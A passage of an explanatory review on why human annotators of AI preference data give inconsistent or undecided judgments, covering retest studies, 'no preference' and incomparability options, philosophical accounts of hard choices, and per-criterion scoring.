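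These results count against the idea that people who switch must have nothing in mind. In the business-plan example, someone might think about the lost savings on Monday and the owner's feelings on Thursday, and have good reasons for both votes. But Zaller and Feldman caution that people changed their answers less than usual in this survey, perhaps because the interviews were close together and made them think. Someone can also mention a reason without caring much about it.

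Psychologists have made a related point about preferences in general. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, instead of looking up one they already hold. For example, a person may choose A over B directly and then give B the higher score. The authors distinguish four types of response that an annotator might give, with a different remedy for each:

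| Type | What happened | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot, and it changes with the context | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task failed, for example because the annotator misread it | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
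| Genuine preference | The answer reflects real values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

### Repeats that nobody planned

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in existing data by searching for cases where an annotator had judged nearly the same thing more than once. They used the datasets PRISM, in which people scored AI responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. If one person's ratings of two similar items differed by at least 15 points, they counted it as an inconsistency.

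By this measure, 19.9% of the matched ratings in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because four of the seven matched pairs of prompts differed in meaning, and the authors expected one prompt in each of those pairs to get a higher harm rating. In the three pairs with equivalent meanings, which are a fairer test, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor.

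PRISM also contains exact repeats. In one exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the AI greeted them and offered help. One person scored this exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and then 54. The authors attribute the varying scores for the greeting to non-attitudes, since it gives people little to have an opinion about. They attribute those for the answer about West to constructed preferences, because a reader might find it balanced one day and evasive another.

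They sorted 44 such exact repeats into their four types and counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole, because they included only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points. The sorting also relied partly on content. For example, an erratic score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because it was a greeting, so the counts are not independent evidence that the types exist.

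Inconsistent annotators can still affect the final labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had similar averages. This difference is why removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

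The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent by 15 points, so the measure may favour people who see harm in almost everything. Filtering could then remove people with more permissive values along with people who answer carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

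One of several objections they consider is that the annotators may not have been paying attention, in which case clearer tasks and better screening would solve most of the problem. They reply that people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items still gave inconsistent ratings, and that the inconsistencies depended on the content and wording. The longer response times in the kidney study also suggest that people can change their answers while thinking hard. But inattention is still a natural explanation for the "Hello" scores, and a repeated rating alone can't rule it out.

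Another objection is that better statistics could handle the problem, since a Bradley–Terry model can include a separate reliability for each annotator and difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but argue that a single scale of noisiness would mix up responses that need different treatment. An annotator with no view adds no information about values, but one whose view depends on the wording does, as long as the developer takes the wording into account. A standard noise model would also have trouble with errors that lean towards lower harm ratings.

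The most practical objection is cost, since money spent repeating a comparison could have paid for a new one. The authors answer that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. Saravanan and colleagues have a similar design in mind, with ordinary votes for most of the data and repeats for a smaller subset. The repeats would be enough to estimate how much disagreement persists on that subset, but not on every pair in a large dataset.

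### Memory, private meanings and torn annotators

The formula for τ assumes that people answer afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer and repeat it, they will seem more settled than they are. If half the annotators in the mild consensus do this, self-disagreement falls from 48% to 24%. The formula then gives τ = 0.48 even though the true value is zero, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the annotators are split into two camps.

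A longer interval gives people time to forget their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues found that most of the papers in their review that gave enough detail repeated items within a single session. Two of the papers compared intervals, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew. But a longer interval also gives people time to change their minds. If five people from each camp of the split population changed sides for good between the two votes, the result would still be 60–40, but self-disagreement would rise from zero to 10% and the estimate of τ would fall from 0.96 to 0.76. No interval avoids both problems completely, so it makes sense to test more than one.

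A consistent answer may also reflect how a person reads the instructions rather than what they value. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators judging which response is more "helpful". One takes this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Each could apply their own meaning consistently. In the business-plan vote, sixty people who read "helpful" as "informative" and forty who read it as "supportive" would give τ = 0.96, the same as two camps with opposed values. They might all agree if the instructions defined the word, but asking them again under the same instructions would not reveal this.

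Stable mistakes cause the same problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that separates lasting differences between annotators from variation in one annotator's answers. Its example of a lasting difference uses the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. One annotator labels it true both times, and another, who lacks the medical knowledge, labels it false both times. If we relied on repeated answers, we would count this as persistent disagreement, although the second annotator is just wrong.

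Repeated forced choices cannot distinguish a mild consensus from an internal conflict. A torn person who tosses a coin and a person whose slight preference keeps changing produce the same pattern of votes, however often they answer. Self-disagreement under internal conflict was 40% instead of 48% only because that population includes twenty firm supporters of the blunt reply. It would still be 40% if the other eighty had slight preferences that changed from day to day. To tell torn people from wavering ones, the developer has to let them answer that they have no preference.

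## Allowing answers other than A or B

The simplest addition to a forced choice is a third button marked "no preference". Suppose the hundred annotators in the business-plan example compare the blunt and gentle replies on a form with this button, and everyone uses it honestly.

| Population | Prefer blunt | No preference | Prefer gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus | 60 on average | 0 | 40 on average |
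| Split population | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Internal conflict | 20 | 80 | 0 |

The share of people who press the button is α, and the share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B is μ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that one anonymous answer per person is enough to recover both. Under internal conflict, α is 0.8 and μ is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. With a hundred annotators, the standard error on that α is about four percentage points. Undecided people also no longer have to guess, so it doesn't matter which way they would have guessed.

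Repeated questions can separate a mild consensus from a split population, but the button cannot, because nobody presses it in either case. In the simulation by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used only the button did not distinguish cases that called for denoising from cases that called for personalisation. A rule that used only repeated questions did not detect when further queries were needed. Only a rule that used both kinds of data reliably chose the right action.

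Asking the same 100 people twice with the button available also shows whether being torn is a lasting trait. If the same 80 people are torn each time, 80% press the button twice. If each person instead has an independent 80% chance of being torn each time, only 64% do.

### Ties and incomparable replies

Someone may have no preference because two replies are equally good, like two gentle replies that differ only in word order. The eighty torn annotators instead find the blunt and gentle replies incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. A single button for both cases gives only the total. Eighty presses could come from eighty people who see a tie, eighty who can't compare the replies, or any mixture. Separate buttons recover both shares, as Saravanan and colleagues also prove.

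The difference matters because people who see a tie would be satisfied with either reply, whereas people who are torn might much prefer a third reply that is both honest and kind. Separate buttons are also safer. If annotators sometimes confuse the two buttons, adding their counts still gives the right α, but nobody can split a merged count afterwards.

Recent projects still merge these answers. Annotators for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) could choose A, B or "Tie", which covered responses of comparable quality as well as cases where neither was clearly better. All eighty torn annotators could reasonably have picked "Tie". The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separates "Tie" from "Both bad / cannot judge". For the business plan, the second label would combine people who think both replies are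 harmful with people who can't tell which is better. Combining "both bad" with "cannot judge" may do little harm in the paper's own task, where annotators had a reference answer to check against.

A more detailed form could offer five answers besides A and B:

| Answer | Meaning | Someone who might give it |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | The replies are equally good overall | A person who thinks the honesty and kindness exactly balance |
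| Cannot compare | Each reply is better in some way, and the annotator can't weigh them | One of the eighty torn annotators |
| Both acceptable | Each reply meets the annotator's minimum standard | A person who would be content with either, but may still prefer one |
| Neither acceptable | Both replies fall below that standard | A person who finds the blunt reply cruel and the gentle one misleading |
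| No view | The annotator has no opinion or can't form one | A person who can't judge whether the plan is weak |

The two acceptability answers work better as a separate question, because someone can accept both replies and still prefer one. "No view" records the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues worry about. Without it, bored or uninformed annotators who answer honestly would have to choose the same answer as people who care about both honesty and kindness.

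### The small-improvement test

Annotators may not know whether they see a tie or can't compare two replies. Philosophers have a test for this that doesn't ask people to classify their own indecision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would beat the musical one, but that seems wrong. The argument in general form, with A+ standing for a slightly improved A, is:

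1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B. This contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally good.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) defends and extends this argument, which philosophers now call the small-improvement argument. Leonard Savage hinted at an older version about preferences in 1954, R. Duncan Luce published it in 1958 and credited Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974.

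For the business plan, the follow-up could use a blunt reply that also names the largest cost to cut. An annotator who had no preference would first say whether this version is better than the original blunt reply and, if so, compare it with the gentle reply. If they now choose the improved reply, they probably saw the original pair as tied, or nearly so. If they still can't choose, they probably find the replies incomparable.

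The developer should also test an improved gentle reply. An annotator might stay undecided when the blunt reply is improved because they slightly prefer the gentle one without realising it. That annotator would choose the improved gentle reply over the original blunt one, whereas a torn annotator would stay undecided in both tests.

Imprecise judgment can still look like incomparability. Suppose an annotator values both original replies at 10 points and the improved blunt reply at 11, but can only see a one-point difference when two texts are nearly identical. They will say the new blunt reply is better than the old one, yet still be unable to choose between it and the gentle reply, even though the original replies were tied. Testing several sizes of improvement would help, because this annotator should start choosing once the gap is large enough to see. But a torn person might also choose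 after a large improvement, so the test is better at finding ties than at proving incomparability.

The test can also identify ties when annotators must choose A or B. If the eighty undecided annotators saw a tie, they would all switch to the improved blunt reply, and the vote would jump from 60–40 to 100–0. The vote would stay near 60–40 if they were torn and chose by coin toss, if there were a mild consensus, or if the annotators were split into two firm camps, so forced choices can't separate these three cases.

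A reward model can't represent the torn annotators' pattern of answers because it gives each response one score. If A and B have equal scores and A+ scores higher than A, then A+ must also score higher than B. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes this point about AI systems that combine several objectives into one number. Keeping the objectives separate isn't enough either, because it doesn't show whether a person is indifferent between two options or can't compare them. For example, three apples and four oranges has more apples but fewer oranges than one apple and seven oranges, and a person could be indifferent between these bundles or unable to compare them.

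Forcing a choice between incomparable options also makes a person look less rational than they are. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model an AI system that learns a person's preferences and can act alone or defer to that person. They prove that the system always remains under the person's supervision if the person is fully rational. But someone who must choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different days. The system will treat this as irrational, and the guarantee will no longer apply in its simple form.

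### Four accounts of a hard choice

The small-improvement test is meant to rule out equality, but philosophers disagree about what remains. Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems more creative overall. There are four main accounts of such cases, which would apply to the blunt and gentle replies as follows:

| Account | Claim about the two replies |
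|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equally good, but we don't know which |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other comparison holds |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that one is better or that they are equal, because "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does |
| Parity | They are comparable in a fourth way, which Chang calls being "on a par" |

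Chang's argument for parity starts with a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The same reasoning works for the replies. If we make the blunt reply slightly less useful at each step, the gentle reply will eventually be clearly better. We can then work back to the original blunt reply and conclude that it is comparable with the gentle one too.

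Critics can object that this resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, yet removing all his hair does. Chang acknowledges the resemblance but argues that hard cases are not borderline cases. Supporters of the vagueness account reply that their account is simpler because everyone already accepts that words have borderline cases. John Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument needs.

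Wang calls the ignorance account a minority view and disagrees with it, but doesn't try to refute it. Wang thinks some choices are hard because of the values involved, not just because information is missing. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, for example, must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, the choice would seem just as hard. A developer could try something similar by telling annotators what each reply would lead to, such as that the blunt reply might save the person's remaining money but leave them humiliated for weeks. Annotators who can then choose were missing facts. A defender of the ignorance account could still say that those who still can't choose don't know how much honesty and kindness matter.

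An annotator might press "cannot compare" under any of these accounts, so the labels can't show which account is right. But the accounts do affect how to interpret the labels. Philosophers often assume that a choice between options can be justified only if they are comparable. If so, no choice between the replies would be justified if they were truly incomparable, while one might be if they were on a par. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. If the replies are on a par in this sense, people who firmly choose the blunt one, people who firmly choose the gentle one and people who can't decide could all be responding reasonably.

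### When people can flip a coin

Experiments show that people without a firm choice do not always behave as if the options were equal. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked Americans which of two patients should get a kidney, in choices like those in the retest studies. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Everyone judged the same 15 pairs, but one group of 60 had to choose a patient, while the other 62 participants could also choose to flip a coin.

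The second group chose the coin 275 times out of 930, or 30% of the time. The same patient won the most votes in both groups on every pair, but the margins differed:

| How the votes are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced group | 83% |
| Coin group, ignoring coin flips | 89% |
| Coin group, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient | 77% |

The researchers rejected both ways of handling the coin flips because neither reproduced the forced votes. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced. This corresponds to a bias c of about 0.42, whereas a fair coin would give zero. A forced vote can therefore overstate μ, the lead as a share of everyone asked. The more popular patient's lead was about 0.67 in the group forced to choose and 0.55 in the group offered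 the coin.

For one pair of patients, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, but 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. Most of the coin-flippers therefore probably leaned towards that patient but didn't want to decide on that basis. McElfresh and colleagues report a similar pattern for two patients who differ only in whether they have three or four drinks a week. Participants who have to choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, while most of those who can flip a coin do so. They may think one drink is too small a reason to deny someone a kidney, or they may not want the responsibility.

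This complicates the idea that a button simply reveals an existing α. Someone with a preference can still choose "Flip a coin" because they want a fair procedure. Fewer of these people might have chosen "I have no preference". An annotator comparing chatbot replies also has less reason to avoid responsibility than someone deciding who gets a kidney, so the 30% figure may not apply to chatbot annotation.

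A larger study tested possible reasons for indecision. Each participant judged 40 random pairs of patients, and after attention checks each group had 132 people. The researchers dropped 26 people who never used the coin and fitted several models to the other 106. In one model, people flip when the patients seem similar. It assigns a score to each of the three answers: the difference in the patients' values u(A) − u(B) for choosing A, the reverse for choosing B, and a constant λ for the coin. The probability of flipping is then

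P(flip) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^(u(A) − u(B)) + e^(u(B) − u(A))).

With λ = 1, someone flips a coin 58% of the time when the patients have equal value, and 27% of the time when one patient's value is two points higher.

This model fitted best for only 29 of the 106 people. A model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving fitted best for 22, and a general-purpose neural network for 30. A model of conflict, in which people tend to flip unless one patient is better on every feature, wasn't the best fit for anyone. This is a reason not to read every "no preference" as a clash of values. But the conflict model was crude, each fit used only 20 answers, and the models' typical accuracy was similar, so we can't tell from this study why any particular person flipped.

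### AI judges and indecision

Adding another answer option may reveal little if an AI system makes the judgments. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025 kidney choices from the earlier study. In the main comparison, each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. When the researchers added the coin option, the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most often, but still much less often than people did.

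The researchers then replaced the coin with four more specific answers: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or the model needs more information. The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. They tested these wordings only on AI models, so the results don't show how human annotators would use them.

Training on human answers made models undecided more often, but mostly in cases where the person had made a choice. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on those people's remaining ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. However, more than 60% of the trained models' coin flips came where the person had chosen an answer, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Newer models may do better. A developer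 who wants AI judges to estimate α would need to check them against people case by case, since a model could match the overall rate of indecision but be undecided about different pairs than people are.

### Accepting more than one reply

Another approach is to ask whether each response is acceptable rather than which is best. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried this in Malaysia with 20 participants and 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. Three AI models each wrote one response to every prompt. Three participants then marked each response acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They could accept all, some or none of the responses.

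On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted each one. Twenty-one prompts had one such response, and one prompt had none. Individual participants accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases (70%), including 85 in which they accepted all three responses. They rejected all three in six cases.

One prompt was about whether a private company should use Malay. All three participants accepted a response with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and business norms. Keeping only the winner would discard the second response. For the business plan, the same kind of rating would show whether the eighty torn annotators would accept both replies or neither. They would press "cannot compare" in both cases, but if they accepted neither,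 the developer would need to write a better reply.

The 79% figure doesn't show that participants agreed about which responses were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Unanimous support is a stricter test. All three participants accepted at least two of the same responses on 23 prompts (21%), compared with about 18% expected from random acceptance.

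Chua and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.09) between how many responses people accepted and how likely they were to agree with the majority. With only 20 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. They describe the study as a diagnostic exercise, not a survey of Malaysian opinion. These participants often accepted several responses when they could, which a forced choice would have hidden. Nobody asked them to compare the responses they accepted, so the study doesn't show how often they had no preference.

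### Can annotators use these answers reliably?

One objection to all these buttons is that people can't reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, and the kidney studies support it. Participants may have chosen the coin option because the patients seemed similar, because both seemed deserving, or because they wanted to be fair. Annotators could mix up "tied", "cannot compare" and "no view" just as easily, and the studies didn't test whether people use these three labels consistently.

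It helps to ask annotators about things they can judge more easily than their own state of mind, such as whether the blunt reply, once improved, beats the gentle one. Developers can also include pairs with a known answer. Two replies that differ only in trivial wording should be tied, and a sensible reply should beat a nonsensical one. An annotator who often chooses "cannot compare" on such pairs has misunderstood the option or isn't trying.

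Another worry is that people will choose an option other than A or B to avoid the effort of comparing two long replies. In the smaller kidney study, between 7 and 35 of the 62 participants chose the coin, depending on the pair, and in the larger study 26 of 132 people never chose it. This suggests that people didn't use the coin mostly to finish quickly, although some may have. In the Malaysian study, accepting everything was the more obvious shortcut, but participants had to justify each rating in writing.

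People may also avoid the extra answers when they should use them. The form in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included "about the same", yet many participants who called one response "slightly better" did not prefer it again three days later. Suppose a quarter of the eighty torn annotators pick a reply anyway, while two of the twenty who prefer the blunt reply press the no-preference button because it is easier. Then 60 + 2 = 62 people press the button, and the estimate of α falls from 0.8 to 0.62.

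Follow-up questions could make this worse. If pressing "cannot compare" always leads to more work, annotators whose pay depends on speed will learn to choose A or B. Asking a follow-up after a random sample of all answers would remove that incentive. A developer could also give a random half of the annotators a form without the extra buttons, as in the kidney studies, to learn which way undecided people lean when they have to choose. But even when annotators use "cannot compare" as intended, their answers don't record which considerations they were torn between.

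## Scoring each criterion and asking for reasons

An annotator can be torn between two replies and still choose the same one every time. Suppose an annotator finds the blunt reply more honest and the gentle reply kinder, and cares about both qualities, but habitually sides with honesty. They choose the blunt reply today and again in two weeks, and they never press "cannot compare" because they can always decide by habit. Their labels look the same as those of someone who sees nothing good in the gentle reply.

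A whole population can behave this way. In the internal-conflict version of the business-plan vote, suppose forty of the eighty torn annotators always fall back on honesty and the other forty on kindness. The vote is still 60–40. Nobody switches or presses a button, so τ is 0.96 and α is 0, as in the split population. Yet many of the eighty would probably welcome a reply that was both honest and kind, unlike the sixty firm supporters of the blunt reply in the split population. A developer has to ask about honesty and kindness separately to notice this difference.

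### One score per criterion

Annotators could score how much better the blunt reply is than the gentle one on each criterion, using negative numbers where the gentle reply is better. Two of them might answer like this:

| | Honesty | Kindness | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | +3 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Second annotator | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Both annotators favour the blunt reply by half a point, so they would cast the same vote and might both call it "slightly better". But the first accepts a much less kind reply to get a much more honest one, while the second doesn't have to give up anything.

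A simple measure can express this. It is only an illustration, not an established standard. Multiply each score by the weight of its criterion, then add up the points for the blunt reply (F) and, separately, the points for the gentle one (G). Then

- lean = F − G
- conflict = the smaller of F and G.

With a weight of one half on each criterion, the first annotator has F = 1.5 and G = 1, which gives a lean of 0.5 and a conflict of 1. The second has F = 0.5 and G = 0, so the lean is again 0.5 but the conflict is 0.

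Psychologists who study mixed feelings use a similar formula. For *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, researchers asked people how positive they found the good side of robots, ignoring the bad, and how negative they found the bad side, ignoring the good. They combined the two ratings as (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, which is high only when both ratings are high. With F and G in place of P and N, it gives 0.75 for the first annotator and −0.25 for the second. According to *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database*, two high ratings indicate ambivalence, two low ratings indicate neutrality, and one of each indicates a one-sided attitude. On a single scale from negative to positive, indifferent people and people with strong mixed feelings may both choose the midpoint, according to *Beyond the bipolar*.

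The illustrative measure depends on the weights. If the first annotator cares nine times as much about honesty as about kindness, F is 2.7, G is 0.2, and the measured conflict falls from 1 to 0.2. This annotator sees that the gentle reply is kinder but isn't torn between the replies. The measure also depends on which criteria are on the form. If the form omits kindness, the first annotator's measured conflict disappears.

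Developers need to keep each person's scores together. Suppose half the annotators give the blunt reply +3 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and the other half give it 0 for honesty and −2 for kindness. The averages are +1.5 and −1, but no individual annotator sees a trade-off. The averages would be the same if every annotator saw a trade-off and scored the reply +1.5 for honesty and −1 for kindness.

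Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, found both patterns in real labels. Their annotators chose up to three emotions for each of 1,677 passages from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. When one of the two most active annotators chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual, and each also chose the two emotions together more often than chance would predict. When the first annotator chose fear, the second chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual, but each chose those two together less often than chance would predict. The annotators therefore seem to have read the same passages differently, rather than each finding both fear and anticipation in them. This difference would not have been visible in the share of votes for each emotion.

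Even developers who collect scores for each criterion may merge them before training. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend who shares a conspiracy theory. One response advises correcting the friend with trustworthy sources, which is more truthful. The other advises listening and asking questions, which is less likely to cause a quarrel. The method converts each judgment on a criterion to a number (0.9 for "A is clearly better", 0.5 for a tie and 0.1 for "B is clearly better") and takes a weighted average. If the weights are equal, an annotator who finds A clearly more truthful and B clearly less harmful ends up at 0.5, the same as one who sees a tie on both. The method also gives more weight to criteria on which annotators agree more, although people can agree about which reply is kinder without thinking that kindness matters most.

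### How often principles conflict

Few preference datasets include scores for separate criteria, but researchers can add them afterwards. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from a project that gathered the public's wishes for AI systems. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which response in each pair followed each principle better, or whether neither did. They applied this to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University.

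At least two principles favoured opposite responses in about 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, the principles that favoured a response all favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either. An AI model judged the principles and nobody asked the annotators whether the choice was hard, so the figure doesn't show how often annotators were torn. It also depends on the list of principles, since each added principle could conflict with the others.

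When two principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often the human label agreed with each. They then gave each principle a priority score, so that σ(difference in scores) predicts how often one principle wins over the other. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to principles instead of responses. With a gap of 1, the higher principle wins about 73% of the time. In HH-RLHF, no principle won every time, but rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest. That ranking makes sense for data that developers collected to reduce harm.

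These rankings hide differences between people just as the 60–40 vote does, because Buyl and colleagues treat everyone who labelled a dataset as a single annotator.

The human labels also went against the principles when these were unanimous, in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary. Some of it may be carelessness, but annotators may also have judged the principles differently from GPT-4o or cared about something missing from the list. Other AI models also disagreed with GPT-4o's unanimous verdicts in HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. GPT-4o almost never did, but it was being compared with its own judgments. Explaining the 28.9% would require asking people to score the principles themselves.

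### When people change their criteria

In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 Americans to think aloud about who should get a kidney. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count, then made three choices. In the first choice, two facts they had called relevant favored different patients. The other two choices came from the earlier retest study, where people had often switched their answers.

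Repeated votes can misrepresent some of these participants. One found a choice really difficult and, unable to decide, went with the patient who would live longer. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longest. If each applied the same tie-breaking rule every time, they would appear on retests to have firm and possibly opposite preferences. A third participant made a choice but said they would not sleep well after it.

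Four of the 20 changed their minds about which facts mattered while explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Asking for criteria can therefore alter the views that a developer wants to measure, and may change the vote. The later view may be better considered. A developer who wants both the initial and the later view could ask for the vote first, then the scores, and then whether the annotator would still vote the same way.

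Participants also struggled with exact weights. Many said that weighing the facts and adding up the results best described what they did, but they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much. Some people's weights changed with the case. One participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Others ignored small differences, or treated having one dependent the same as having two. A fixed weighted average of honesty and kindness would therefore only roughly describe how such people choose. Asking annotators to rank the criteria for each case may be more realistic than asking for numerical weights.

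### How disagreement came to count as information

Scores can show that a person finds one response more honest and another kinder, but many disagreements between annotators have nothing to do with values. Annotators misread prompts, overlook mistakes and prefer different response lengths. Language researchers long treated all disagreement as error to remove by majority vote, discussion or filtering.

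Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this view in their 2015 article "Truth is a lie". *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) summarises their approach, CrowdTruth, as the idea that disagreement can reflect real differences in how people interpret a text rather than a failure of annotation. In 2022, Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" and argued that researchers should not assume such variation is error. This work contributed to perspectivism, the position that datasets should keep individual judgments.

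Larger samples supported the idea. According to *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), one team collected 50 judgments on each of nearly 500 sentence pairs in 2019, and another collected 100 on each of about 3,000 items in 2020. Disagreement persisted on most items in the second dataset, whereas a clear answer should have emerged as judgments accumulated if the disagreement came only from occasional carelessness.

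In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), AI models agreed with human coders much less often on texts that had divided two other coders. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the coding instructions. That is plausible, but models trained on human writing might also reproduce human disputes over values.

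### What annotators disagree about

The most detailed breakdown of why people disagree when comparing AI responses comes from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, and three to five scored each response in HelpSteer2. The researchers left out pairs where every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

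The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten types. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt, with responses that answer different readings of it | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
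| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the AI system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. The researchers counted style or an unclear prompt as a factor in more than 75% of the disagreements. In one typical pair, the answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. A preference for the shorter answer is real and may last, but it isn't a moral value. A developer can often handle such cases with little effort by asking the user what they meant or letting them set the length.

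Disagreements closer to moral values were mainly about safety and refusals. One prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response listed some, and the other said physical discipline is never acceptable. Such cases were fairly common in MultiPref and nearly absent from HelpSteer2, so the share of value conflicts depends heavily on the dataset's prompts. A dataset of requests for personal advice might have a very different share from either.

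The percentages are rough, and each could easily be off by ten points because the samples were small. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, and three of them then independently coded 50 more from each to check the scheme. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A more basic problem is that the researchers inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators. If one response is longer and also more honest, a reader may attribute the disagreement to length when it was about honesty. The blunt and gentle replies would be hard to classify because the list has no category for tone. A pair of responses also can't reveal the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues looked for.

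### Letting annotators explain and check

Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked four annotators to read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or left it open. The annotators could choose more than one answer and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each answer, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its answer, which added 7,732 judgments.

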